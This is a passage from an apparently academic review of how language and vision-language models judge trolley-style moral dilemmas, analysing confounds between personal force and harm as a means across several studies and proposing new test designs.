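Real collections have had the same problem. Christensen and colleagues report that in an earlier set by Moore and colleagues, every personal dilemma used the victim as a means, while the impersonal dilemmas were evenly divided between means and side effects. That is the same arrangement as in the linked set. Christensen and colleagues added personal dilemmas with harm as a side effect, which weakened the link but didn't remove it:

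| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | 16 | 7 |
| **Impersonal** | 12 | 11 |

Sixteen of the 28 means stories are personal (57 percent), compared with 7 of the 18 side-effect stories (39 percent). If personal involvement lowered a model's approval by 30 points, the estimated means effect would be off by about −5 points (0.18 × −30).

This error would make a model seem more opposed to using the victim than it is. The link between the two factors therefore can't explain why Nie and colleagues found no clear means effect in ChatGPT and GPT-4.

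Other links could work in the opposite direction. The agent is among the people saved in 12 of the 28 means stories (43 percent) and 10 of the 18 side-effect stories (56 percent). Nie and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 preferred acts that benefited only other people. If that preference shifted approval by 20 points, it would raise approval of the means stories by about 2.5 points relative to the side-effect stories and hide part of any aversion to harm as a means. These errors are small compared with the 29-point margin.

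The link could distort the force estimate more. Suppose the stories in each of the four groups had the average human ratings from Greene and colleagues' reanalysis, on a scale from 1 to 7. The 23 personal stories would average 3.41 and the 23 impersonal ones 3.90, so the estimated effect of force would be −0.49. If we instead calculate the effect separately for means and side-effect stories, and weight the two results by the number of stories of each kind, we get −0.29. Subtracting the overall averages exaggerates the effect of force because more of the personal stories than the impersonal ones use the victim as a means.

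Force lowered people's ratings only when the victim was used as a means, but neither figure shows this. Nie and colleagues give one average for each factor, so their results can't show whether any model has the same interaction.

Nie and colleagues acknowledged that their selection of stories could have biased the estimates, but argued that stories from many papers, each testing different theories, should mix the factors more or less at random. This argument is less convincing for the moral stories, which come from only four papers and probably mostly from one.

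Even matched versions of one story don't always separate personal force from using the victim as a means. Christensen and colleagues wrote a personal and an impersonal version of each of 23 scenarios. Since 16 personal versions use the victim as a means but only 12 impersonal ones do, at least four scenarios change both factors at once, as the switch and footbridge cases do. In one of these, Burning Building, the personal version, with harm as a means, had an average human rating of 3.40, while the impersonal version, with harm as a side effect, had 5.28.

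Selecting a balanced set from the same dilemmas avoids this problem. *Meanness trumps language*, a study of bilingual people's moral choices, used 16 of them. All 16 involved harm as a means, and eight were personal and eight impersonal. In each group, the agent was among the people saved in half the stories, and the victim's death was avoidable in half. Giving these stories to a model would show the effect of personal involvement when the victim is always a means. But with only eight stories in each group, one unusual plot could strongly affect the results. Researchers can also write new dilemmas that include every combination of factors.

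### Testing the push directly

Greene and colleagues' four footbridge versions share one plot, so they can be compared without averaging over different plots. The agent pushes the victim by hand or with a pole, or uses a nearby or remote switch to drop the victim through a trapdoor. No published study appears to have given a model the pole version or either trapdoor version.

Some studies of models draw conclusions about force from less precise comparisons. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven models endorsed pulling the lever and one declined to choose. Six rejected the push, one declined and Gemini endorsed it. The paper concludes that the models' answers reflect the moral significance of personal force and intention, but its two cases differ in both, so the comparison can't separate their effects. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025)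 illustrates the difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas with the same contrast between pushing and flipping a switch. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes personal force as direct physical contact, but pushing someone with a pole applies personal force without contact.

The closest existing result is probably from Engel and colleagues' altered footbridge story, in which the model pulls a lever that leads another man to shove the victim. A model might give this low approval because of the other man's push. Even high approval wouldn't show that the model would approve of dropping the victim through a trapdoor.

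With all four versions, each possible explanation predicts a different pattern. The approval rates below are invented.

| What lowers approval | Hands | Pole | Nearby switch | Remote switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Personal force | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Closeness | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| None of these | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

People's ratings resemble the second row. A model's answers might combine several patterns. If its approval rates were 20, 30, 55 and 60 percent, contact would account for 10 points of the 40-point gap, force for 25 and closeness for 5.

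The last row has more than one explanation because the plan uses the victim in all four versions. A model might reject them all because it opposes harm as a means, or because it opposes dropping a safe person onto a track. The stories about Dennis and Evan can help distinguish these explanations. Each man pulls a lever that drops someone from a footbridge, but only Evan needs the victim to slow the boxcar. If a model approves of Dennis's act more than Evan's, it probably objects to using the victim. If it rejects both equally, the drop may be enough to explain its answers.

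The test would be especially informative for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, which accepted the loop case but rejected the ordinary footbridge push. If they also accepted the remote footbridge case, they would have to be rejecting the push because of force, contact or closeness. If they rejected the remote case, something other than the push would have to be enough for them to reject it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 rejected even the loop case, so they might answer no to all four versions. Ratings from 1 to 7 would be more useful for these models.

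With 1,000 independent answers to each version, the margin of error for a difference between two approval rates is at most about 4.4 points. A researcher should also test other stories, such as the speedboat one, in case the result depends on the footbridge texts.

The texts need careful matching too. A trapdoor story, unlike a pushing story, has to explain the switch, so the two could differ in length and in how mechanical the act seems. Mentioning the pole, the trapdoor and the switch in every version would reduce these differences and leave the agent's position and method as the main ones.

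## Do the distinctions hold in stories without a trolley?

New stories help test whether a model is only repeating the published verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases. In the main study of this kind, from 2024, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated harm less permissible as a means than as a side effect, and so did people. But the difference in people's ratings was tiny, the harms were mild, and the study did not vary personal force.

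### Three steps away from the famous cases

The smallest change from the standard trolley dilemma is to describe a case without naming it. In Himmelreich's tests, this changed several models' answers, but the story is still easy to recognize.

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, kept the trolley but reworded the story. They gave that model 15 prompts with different switching mechanisms and 16 with different kinds of people at risk, all setting one life against five. The model recommended intervening in 19 answers, recommended against it in one, and made no definite recommendation in the other 11. The researchers kept only one answer per prompt, so some of this variation could be random.

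Dasdan and colleagues also recorded which of the model's neurons were most active and used software to describe what each of these responds to. Some of the descriptions matched the vocabulary of the switching mechanism. The researchers suggest that such incidental words might change a verdict, which they call the vocabulary-trap hypothesis. They did not alter the neurons to see whether the verdicts changed, so the hypothesis is unconfirmed.

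Rewording may also fail to hide where a story came from. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post to remove the forum's typical language and structure. The researchers then asked the same model three times whether the new text seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 7.2 percent of posts that never got a yes. A yes doesn't prove that the model had memorized the post, because it may have recognized only the type of quarrel. Still, paraphrasing does little to hide the source of a dilemma as famous as the trolley problem.

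The largest step replaces the trolley with another setting that has the same causal structure. *R.U.Psycho?* includes a version of the switch decision set in an airplane crash, but no matching version in which the victim is a means. *CORDA* covers more settings, with 15 dilemmas in each of six categories, to check whether models apply moral rules consistently when the context changes. Changing the setting can easily change the causal structure too, as two of its examples show. In one, a surgeon sacrifices a patient to save five others with transplants. In the other, someone must go overboard from a crowded lifeboat. By Thomson's test, only the surgeon's plan needs the victim, because there would be no organs to transplant if the patient vanished, whereas the lifeboat would be lighter and the others would be saved if the passenger vanished.

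### How OffTheRails builds its stories

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, started from the causal structure and had GPT-4 write stories to fit it. They call the resulting set of stories OffTheRails. Each story follows one of two causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects:

- Harm as a means: action → harm → good outcome
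- Harm as a side effect: good outcome ← action → harm

The first graph is a chain in which the action brings about the good outcome only through the harm. In the second, the action is a common cause of the harm and the good outcome.

Fränken and colleagues varied two other factors, whether the harm is evitable and whether the agent causes it by acting or fails to prevent someone else from causing it. An evitable harm depends on the agent, while an inevitable one would happen anyway from another cause. With two options for each of the three factors, each scenario has eight versions, so the 50 scenarios give 400 items.

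GPT-4 wrote the parts of each story, such as the action, the harm and the good outcome, and a program joined them. Fränken and colleagues used two stages because GPT-4 could not reliably tell means from side effects when it wrote both kinds in one reply. In the first stage, they requested the two kinds separately, and a person checked the results. In the second, GPT-4 added the sentences that make the harm evitable or inevitable and the agent active or passive.

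An earlier version of the project shows the problem. *Off The Rails*, a 2023 workshop paper by Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues, used one prompt to request both structures. The prompt stated in capital letters that the harm in the side-effect story must not be necessary for the good outcome. Two of the authors checked the completed templates for all 50 scenarios. One judged that 88 percent followed the assigned structure, and the other judged that 92 percent did.

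### What people and models answered

For the 2024 study, 100 people rated ten of the scenarios in all eight versions, a total of 80 items. Each person rated 16 items, so each item received 20 ratings. On a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), people rated whether what the agent did was morally permissible and whether the agent intended the negative outcome. GPT-4 rated every item 20 times and Claude 2.1 rated every item five times, both at a temperature of 1.

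Both models rated harm as a means as less permissible and more intended than harm as a side effect, as people did. Fränken and colleagues show the models' average ratings only in a graph and print no effect sizes for them. The only printed effect sizes for a model come from the 2023 paper, which tested the same version of GPT-4 on earlier stories. The table gives the rating for means minus the rating for side effects, with 95 percent credible intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true difference. The signs are reversed from the 2023 paper, where the difference is side effects minus means.

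| | People, 2024 | People, 2023 | GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permissible** | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | −0.09 (−0.19 to 0.02) | −0.05 (−0.29 to 0.18) |
| **Intended** | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) | 0.33 (0.22 to 0.43) | 0.85 (0.35 to 1.37) |

The effect on people's permissibility ratings was very small, at 0.09 points, or about 2 percent of the four points between the ends of the scale. In Greene and colleagues' reanalysis of older stories, the means effect without personal force was 0.67 on a scale spanning six points, or about 11 percent. In the new stories, evitability had a larger effect, with people rating evitable harm 0.24 points less permissible than inevitable harm.

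The stories also failed to reproduce the usual finding that people judge harmful actions worse than harmful omissions. Here, people rated actions 0.08 points more permissible (0.02 to 0.15). Fränken and colleagues had predicted the opposite and treat the result as no credible effect. They suggest that these omissions are unusual because the agent fails to stop another person instead of letting events take their course, and point out that readers may have imagined someone else stepping in to do the same thing. Either problem could make the stories a weak test of distinctions that people draw clearly elsewhere.

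In the 2023 results, GPT-4 rated harm as a means as far more intended than harm as a side effect, but its permissibility ratings for the two hardly differed. This suggests that the distinction can affect a model's ratings of intention without much effect on its ratings of permissibility. If judgments of intention drive the means effect, as Cushman and Young proposed for people, the large difference in intention should have produced a visible difference in permissibility. However, the interval for GPT-4's permissibility effect includes the human value of −0.09, so the data don't show that the distinction affected its permissibility ratings less than people's.

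Claude 2, the other model in the 2023 paper, showed no clear pattern for either statement. By 2024 both models' ratings moved in the expected direction, but Fränken and colleagues had changed the stories, the number of answers per item and the version of Claude. We can't tell which change caused the difference.

Across the items, correlations between the models' ratings and people's ranged from 0.44 to 0.58. A model could reach this range if its ratings depended only on how bad each harm was or whether it was inevitable, so the correlations don't measure agreement about means and side effects.

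### Are the harms really means?

In the 2023 stories, the means stories described worse harms than the side-effect stories. Five members of the laboratory rated the harm at 4.1 out of 5 on average in the means stories and 2.8 in the side-effect stories. One means story involved ordering the killing of a child to gain approval for a military mission, while one side-effect story involved tired kindergarten children. A model that disapproved more of the means stories might have been responding only to the severity of the harm.

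Fränken and colleagues corrected this in 2024. They had GPT-4 write mild and severe versions, and 80 people rated how good or bad each outcome was. The ratings did not differ credibly between the means and side-effect stories. The main experiment then used only mild harms with mild benefits, because severe harm had obscured the effects of the other factors in the earlier study. It therefore shows how the models judged inconvenience and disappointment, but not whether they would distinguish two ways of killing someone.

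Some of the stories may not involve harm as a means. In the paper's main example, an architect named Noor can renovate a city park, and the text presents the temporary loss of the park as a means of improving its facilities. The renovation requires closing the park, but Noor could do it just as well if nobody used the park and nobody was disappointed. By Thomson's test, the residents' disappointment is therefore a side effect, although the story labels it as a means.

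A 2023 example has a similar problem. A planner demolishes a historical building to make room for a hospital. The building is in the way, like the man who blocks Joe's path to the switch in the obstacle push case, and the hospital would be easier to build if the old building weren't there. If many of the means stories are like these two, the small effect in humans is unsurprising, because the stories contain little of what makes the footbridge case objectionable.

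The phrase "as a means to" may itself influence the answers. Noor's story introduces the harm with "As a means to improve some of the park's facilities". Philosophers often use the phrase when they condemn an act, so a model could associate it with moral criticism and lower its rating without working out what causes what. People could also respond to the phrase, but a model trained on philosophy texts has probably had more exposure to this use than most survey participants.

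Some evidence suggests that single words can have such effects inside a model. Liga (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested 14 open models with 227 minimal pairs of short phrases, with and without the word "morally". Liga identified internal features (patterns extracted from a model's activity) that responded mostly to the word "morally", not to what the phrase was about. But the models didn't rely on that word alone. When the prompt did not ask for a judgment, removing the relevant attention heads, which pass information between words, eliminated 37 to 39 percent of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads. Liga did not test "as a means to", so that phrase's influence on OffTheRails is unknown.

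Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. First, GPT-4 both wrote the stories and judged them, and Fränken and colleagues warn on a conference poster that this can introduce bias. This is less worrying because Claude's results were similar. Second, the means and side-effect stories came from separate requests, so they were not minimal pairs and could differ in the action, the people and the kind of harm, even if the harms were equally severe on average.

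The result also comes from only ten scenarios, the same ones for both models. GPT-4 gave 1,600 ratings for each statement and Claude 400. More ratings reduce the randomness in a model's answers about those scenarios, but they do not show whether the result would hold in others.

### Do models notice what the text doesn't point out?

If the phrase "as a means to" were removed, a model would have to infer that the plan depends on the harm. Two studies of whether models identify morally relevant details reach different conclusions.

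*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people on 12 published stories, three of them from OffTheRails, and 12 new ones. The new stories mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. For each story, the models and the people listed the morally relevant features, explained why they mattered and gave a judgment. Almost 600 other people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers without being asked which verdict was correct.

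On the published stories, four of the six models did better than the human answers at identifying relevant features, and none did worse. On the new stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the human answers, and no model did better. Kilov and colleagues report these results as log odds, which can be converted into win rates. GPT-4o's score of 0.33 on the published stories means it would win about 58 percent of comparisons with the human answer, and Claude's score of −0.35 on the new stories means it would win about 41 percent.

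These differences are modest, and the comparison favored people in that Kilov and colleagues used the best of several human answers to each story but the first answer from each model. That can't explain the decline between the two experiments, since they chose answers the same way in both. The new stories were unfamiliar, contained more irrelevant detail and had fewer moral cues, and any of these could have caused the decline by making the models' task harder.

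Most of the same researchers later reached a more optimistic conclusion with newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 stories. They then added irrelevant details, short emotional narratives or unrelated chat histories, and measured how similar in meaning the new lists were to the originals, with 1 as the maximum. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated stories. The added material often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not the lists' main content.

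This result is reassuring about distraction but provides little evidence about whether models distinguish means from side effects. As Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, a model that gave the same generic list every time would get a perfect score. The measure could also miss the difference between a means and a side effect. Lists for the loop and man-in-front cases would both mention one death, five lives saved and a deliberate choice, so they could be very similar even if only one mentioned that the plan depends on the victim.

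Models that notice the same features may still reach different verdicts. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, gave GPT-4.1 and three small open models moral dilemmas preceded by short narratives about things like a picnic or a foul smell. When both options in a dilemma broke a moral rule, the narratives changed the probability of choosing an option by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that changing how everyday conflicts were presented, without adding moral evidence, changed whom models blamed.

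Shifts of this size are about as large as the biggest gap between the loop and man-in-front cases in the human studies, so an incidental difference in wording could create or hide a means effect in a single pair of stories. Shaw and colleagues averaged the sizes of the shifts regardless of direction, and shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel out over many stories. But in dilemmas with a clearly right answer, unpleasant narratives tended to move models toward the wrong one, by 30 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Averaging would not remove a bias like that if one type of story were consistently more unpleasant than the other.

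### A four-version test in a new setting

A better test would vary both factors within one unfamiliar story and change as few words as possible. The following example is invented:

Poison gas is leaking into a control room and will soon kill the five people trapped there. The floor of a small chamber across the corridor is a pressure plate. When at least **30 / 100** kilograms rest on the plate, the chamber door shuts and a valve sends the gas into the chamber instead of the control room. Tom, who weighs 80 kilograms, is standing in the chamber's doorway, in front of a 40-kilogram cart. There is no time to warn him. Mara is standing behind the cart. She can save the five only by moving the cart into the chamber, which she would do by **pressing the button that starts its motor / pushing it with her hands**. If she does, the cart will carry Tom in with it, and the gas will kill him.

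The choices in bold give four versions:

| | Mara presses the button | Mara pushes the cart |
|---|---|---|
| **Plate needs 30 kg** | Side effect, no personal force | Side effect, personal force |
| **Plate needs 100 kg** | Means, no personal force | Means, personal force |

If the plate requires 30 kilograms, the cart alone is heavy enough and the rescue would work without Tom, but if it requires 100 kilograms, his weight is needed too. When Mara pushes the cart, her muscles move Tom through a rigid object, as when the footbridge agent uses a pole, whereas when she presses the button, the motor moves him.

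Everything else stays constant across the four versions. Tom starts out safe, moves the same distance and dies the same way. Mara stands in the same place and never touches him. The number of lives at stake and the certainty of the outcome are also the same. Neither version of the plate uses a phrase such as "as a means to" or "side effect".

If a model's ratings depend only on whether the victim is used, both 100-kilogram versions should get lower ratings. If they depend only on personal force, both pushing versions should. A model that responds as people did in Greene and colleagues' experiments should give its lowest rating to the version in which Mara pushes the cart and the plate needs Tom's weight, and its ratings of the other three should differ less. Some models may reject all four versions because Tom starts out safe, so a researcher should ask for ratings.

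The change from 30 to 100 kilograms is easy to overlook, so a researcher could add a second set of prompts that states whether the cart alone is heavy enough. If a means effect appears only in the second set, the model probably gives weight to the distinction but doesn't work it out from the numbers. If the effect appears in neither set, asking the model whether the five would survive without Tom would help show whether it missed the distinction or gave it no moral weight. Human participants should judge the same texts, because they may overlook the number too.

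A model may still recognize the story as a variant of the trolley problem. Its memory of the footbridge verdict could then lower its ratings whenever Mara pushes the cart, so lower ratings would not be clear evidence of an effect of personal force. Memory alone is less likely to explain a difference between the two weights, because the model would first have to work out in which version Tom is needed.

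One story would not be enough, since its result might depend on the gas, the cart or the chamber. If the true means effect varied between settings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average over ten settings would have a margin of error of about 6 points (1.96 × 10 ÷ √10), even with unlimited answers to each story. With 40 settings, the margin would be about 3 points. Writing each story in two equivalent wordings, as *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* does for ten of its scenarios, would show how much of the variation comes from phrasing.

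## Does showing the dilemma as a picture change the result?

Some models' answers are less opposed to using a victim as a means when the dilemma is presented as an image than when it is presented as text. Yang, Xu and colleagues report this in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, using a collection of illustrated dilemmas called the Moral Dilemma Simulation. They also vary personal force in the dilemmas but report no result for it.

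### Eight versions of each dilemma

The collection contains 23 dilemmas. Each has eight versions, because Yang and colleagues vary three factors independently: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the agent uses personal force, and whether the agent benefits. This avoids a problem with older collections, in which dilemmas that involved a push were also more likely to involve harm as a means.

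A program fills a template with characters, GPT-4.1-mini rewrites the text so that it reads smoothly, and a rendering engine draws the scene in the style of a simple video game. There are 84,240 samples in three sets:

- 2,105 samples from nine dilemmas vary the numbers, from ten deaths to save one person to one death to save ten.
- 71,895 samples from all 23 dilemmas keep the numbers equal and vary one characteristic at a time, such as age or profession.
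- 10,240 samples of the switch case vary the numbers, race, gender and profession together.

Yang and colleagues tested six models that accept images: LLaVA-v1.6-34B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Llama 3.2 90B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They set the temperature to zero and told the models to answer only yes or no. In the printed examples, yes always means doing the proposed act.

Each model judged the dilemmas in three formats. In the text format, it read a typed description. In the image format, it read the description printed in a picture of the scene. In the caption format, it first described the picture and copied out the printed text, then decided from those two texts without the picture.

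Yang and colleagues attribute any difference between text and captions to the extra detail, and any difference between captions and images to vision itself. But in their caption prompt, they also ask for the "consequences and related moral conflict". So in the caption format, a model writes a short analysis of the dilemma before deciding, which it doesn't do in the other two formats. The difference between captions and images could come from the lack of this analysis.

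### The objection to using a victim fades

Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of harm as a means from the largest set. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a yes, and reported results for two models. The number in brackets is how much using the victim multiplies the odds of acting.

| Format | Llama 3.2 90B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Text | −0.42 (0.66) | Not significant |
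| Caption | −0.24 (0.79) | −0.02 (0.98) |
| Image | +0.06 (1.06) | +0.15 (1.16) |

The first number in each cell is in log odds, so in text, Llama's odds of acting in the means stories are e^−0.42, or about 0.66, times its odds in the side-effect stories. If Llama acted in 50 percent of the side-effect stories, which is odds of 1 to 1, it would act in about 40 percent of the means stories. With images, the same calculation gives about 51 percent for Llama and 54 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

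When the dilemmas are given as text, whether the harm is a means or a side effect changes Llama's answers less than it changes people's on average. In the yes-or-no studies pooled by Feltz and May, the odds of approval were about 0.46 times as high when the victim was used as a means as when the harm was a side effect, in stories that did not differ in physical contact. The comparison is rough because the two collections of stories are very different.

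Llama's effect changed by 0.48 between text and image, and 0.18 of that change had already appeared with captions. More than a third of the loss therefore occurred when Llama was deciding from text alone.

The size of these effects is less certain than the table suggests. Yang and colleagues say they show only significant effects, but −0.02 seems too small to be significant. With 71,895 answers split evenly between means and side-effect stories, the margin of error for a difference in log odds is at least 0.03. Yang and colleagues don't say how they coded the stories, but they may have used −1 for side effects and 1 for means, instead of 0 and 1, which could explain the discrepancy. The true difference would then be twice the printed number, and Llama's factor in text would be 0.43 instead of 0.66.

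The margin of error is also calculated as if every sample were a separate story, but the set has only 23 plots, and 4,920 of its samples retell the trolley dilemma with different characters. The regression adds factors in steps but apparently does not adjust for samples that share a plot. A few unusual plots could therefore produce an effect as small as GPT-4o-mini's +0.15.

### What the labels cover

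Some stories labelled "means" don't use the victim as a means in the usual sense. In one version of the lifeboat dilemma, the agent pulls two weak passengers into the water so that the boat stays afloat. By Thomson's test, the harm to them is a side effect, as in *CORDA*'s lifeboat story. In another story, a boss can arrange for one employee to get more of a bonus than an equally deserving colleague, but the boss could reward the first employee just as well if the colleague didn't exist.

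The versions of a dilemma can also differ in more than the three factors. One version of the "footbridge" dilemma has no bridge. Instead, the agent is driving a car with faulty brakes and can steer it away from six people and into three. This version differs from one with a push in the setting, the agent's role and the danger to the victims.

The dilemmas behind the table also differ from the usual trolley cases in having equal numbers on each side, so a sacrifice saves no more lives than it takes. In the lifeboat dilemma, for example, the agent drowns two people to save a sheep and a fox. The results therefore show how models respond to using a victim as a means when there is little reason to sacrifice anyone, and the effect might be different with five lives at stake.

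The label for personal force is broader still. It covers agents who don't push anyone, such as one who calls a friend's parents after the friend self-harms, one who accompanies a child to a party, and one who swears an oath at a national ceremony. The label seems closer to Christensen and colleagues' broad "personal" category than to personal force.

### The missing result for personal force

Yang and colleagues' main text does not report an effect for personal force. According to the regression appendix, they first estimated the separate effects of force, harm as a means and benefit to the agent, and then added every combination of these factors. This analysis could have shown whether models object to force mainly when it is used on a victim who is needed for the plan to work, as Greene and colleagues found in people. But the appendices contain no estimate for force or for its interaction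 with harm as a means.

Yang and colleagues show only significant effects, so the force effect may have been too small or too uncertain to include. The label is also so broad that even a precise estimate of zero would reveal little about pushing.

The missing interaction also makes the results for harm as a means harder to interpret. The paper doesn't specify whether the printed effects come from the regression with interaction terms or the one without. If the regression had no interaction terms, Llama's −0.42 is an average over stories with and without force. If it included them and coded each factor as 0 or 1, the −0.42 applies only to stories in which the agent uses no force and gains nothing.

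### Do images trigger something like intuition?

Yang and colleagues suggest that images trigger fast, intuitive responses that override the more careful reasoning models show in text. They base this on dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind.

With images, models lose their objection to using a victim as a means, which fits this analogy badly. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues describe the version of the theory that Greene applied to moral judgment, in which a quick emotional response makes people reject the footbridge push and deliberate reasoning leads them to accept it. If images made models more intuitive in this sense, their objection to using a victim should grow stronger.

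Research on visual imagery in people is consistent with this. *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means* reports three experiments on moral judgments about sacrificing one person to save others. People who tended to think in pictures disapproved of the sacrifice more than people who tended to think in words, and a task that interfered with visual imagery reduced disapproval. Based on the third experiment, the paper attributes this to people picturing the harm to the victim more than the rescue of the others.

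Virtual reality complicates the comparison. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) put 20 people on a virtual footbridge with a joystick for pushing the man, and 70 percent pushed him. In a separate group of 20 who read the story, 20 percent called the push acceptable and 10 percent said they would do it. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, describes several other footbridge experiments in which people sacrificed the victim more often in virtual reality than in text. In one, 53 percent pushed the victim and 55 percent sacrificed her when a gesture replaced the push, so the change made little difference.

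These experiments changed more than the visual presentation. On the virtual footbridge, the people on the track shouted for help and a voice told participants to push now if they were going to. Participants also had to act instead of giving an opinion, which may affect their choices even without a picture. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, Francis, Terbeck and colleagues (2017) had people read dilemmas as text and respond by pushing a robotic handle against resistance. These participants chose the sacrifice 54 percent of the time on average, while a group that only answered questions called it acceptable 33 percent of the time and said they would do it 41 percent of the time. The models in the Moral Dilemma Simulation only answered yes or no, so their task was closer to answering a survey than to acting on the virtual footbridge.

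Yang and colleagues report no human answers to their own scenes, so we don't know whether people object to harm as a means in these stories, or whether the pictures would change their judgments.

### Simpler explanations

Models may make less use of the story when it is inside an image. Llama's answers to the set with varying numbers fit this explanation well. In text, its probability of acting was about 10 percent when acting would kill ten people for every one it saved, and about 60 percent when acting would save ten for every one it killed. With images, the probability stayed between 30 and 35 percent whatever the numbers. Most models also lost much of their preference for saving humans over animals. Less use of the description might explain this loss, but fast intuition like that of humans probably wouldn't, because it would still distinguish a person from a pig.

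Yang and colleagues argue that the models could read the images, because their transcriptions were usually more than 95 percent similar to the printed text. Every model exceeded 95 percent on the set used for the means results. On the switch-case set, the average fell to 84 percent for Llama and 67 percent for GPT-4o-mini, partly because the scores count refusals to transcribe as failures.

A model that can accurately transcribe text in an image may still reason less well from it than from typed text. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave models the same problems as typed text and as pictures of text. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 94 percent of a set of grade-school math problems in typed form but only 31 percent as images. When it first transcribed the images and then received its own transcriptions as text, it solved 95 percent. The gap arose mainly because most models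 wrote much shorter answers to images and skipped steps. Skipped steps can't directly explain the moral results, since Yang and colleagues asked for a bare yes or no in every format. GPT-5.2 did equally well on these math problems in both forms, so the effect of images may be weaker in newer models.

A general shift toward acting explains some results better than others. LLaVA acted about 10 percent of the time in text but almost every time with images, regardless of the numbers. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older and smaller model from the same family. It answered yes more than 90 percent of the time on three tests where yes was correct about half the time.

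A bias toward answering yes could weaken the means effect. Suppose a model acts in 50 percent of side-effect stories and 40 percent of means stories, an effect of −0.41 in log odds. If it then starts answering yes automatically half the time, the rates rise to 75 and 70 percent and the effect shrinks to −0.25. Automatic answers can only move an effect toward zero, though, so they can't produce GPT-4o-mini's +0.15. Images also didn't make Llama act almost every time, as they did with LLaVA.

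Images can also make models less willing to act. On the project's website, Yang and colleagues show Gemini agreeing to report a friend for cheating when the dilemma is presented as text, but declining when it is presented as an image. In *ABHBench* (2026), models decide whether to sacrifice an android for information. Adding images made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 much less willing to do so, while smaller open models showed no consistent change.

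The effect of benefit to the agent also changed with the format. In LLaVA it went from −0.17 in text to −0.05 with captions and +0.46 with images. An effect of +0.46 multiplies the odds of acting by about 1.6, but if LLaVA already acted 97 percent of the time, that would raise the rate only to about 98 percent. Still, images affected more than the objection to using a victim.

Fewer refusals probably don't explain the difference between text and images. Yang and colleagues argue that images bypass safety training, partly because Gemini refused less often when given images. But in the set used for the means results, its refusal rate fell only from 1.06 percent with text to 0.51 percent with images. Even if all the extra refusals in text concerned means stories, they would change the approval rate for those stories by only about one percentage point. Yang and colleagues give no refusal rates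 for Llama or GPT-4o-mini on the moral questions.

The best explanation therefore seems to be that Llama makes less use of the story and that LLaVA answers yes automatically. GPT-4o-mini's slight preference for harm as a means remains unexplained.

### Separating the picture from the printed text

The image format both turns the description into pixels and adds a drawing of the scene. *TokenSwap* (2026), a benchmark that replaces words in questions with images, illustrates how to separate these two changes. Models lost much less accuracy when the replacement was a picture of the written word than when it was a picture of the thing it named. *TokenSwap* also added blank white images to the original text to check whether longer input alone caused the loss.

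A researcher could give each dilemma to a model as typed text, as typed text with a blank image, as an image of the description on a plain background, and as an image of the description in the full scene. If the means effect disappears when the description is printed on a plain background, the drawing isn't needed to explain the loss. The drawing does contribute if the effect disappears only when the scene is added. In every format, the researcher could also ask a separate question based on Thomson's test to check whether the model understood the victim's role.

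## Do the reasons models give match their verdicts?

Asking a model for its reasons is another way to find out what its verdict depends on. When models from five companies judged the footbridge case, four rejected the push, and all four objected that pushing uses the victim as a means. Yet two of the four accepted the loop case, where the plan depends on the victim just as much. The reason those two models gave therefore doesn't explain which cases they accept and which they reject.

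### What models cite against the push

The reasons come from *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, which tested each model with reasoning turned off and on. Of its 3,000 requests, 2,963 produced a usable answer. The prompt asked for a verdict and a confidence score, then for one of six ethical frameworks, two or three sentences of reasoning, and a one-sentence principle. The model therefore wrote its explanation after stating its verdict.

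The paper prints one footbridge answer per model:

| Model | Verdict, reasoning off | Verdict, reasoning on | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not permissible | Not permissible | Pushing uses the stranger as a "mere means", unlike redirecting a threat |
| GPT-5.5 | Not permissible | Not reported | It intentionally uses an innocent person as a means, without consent |
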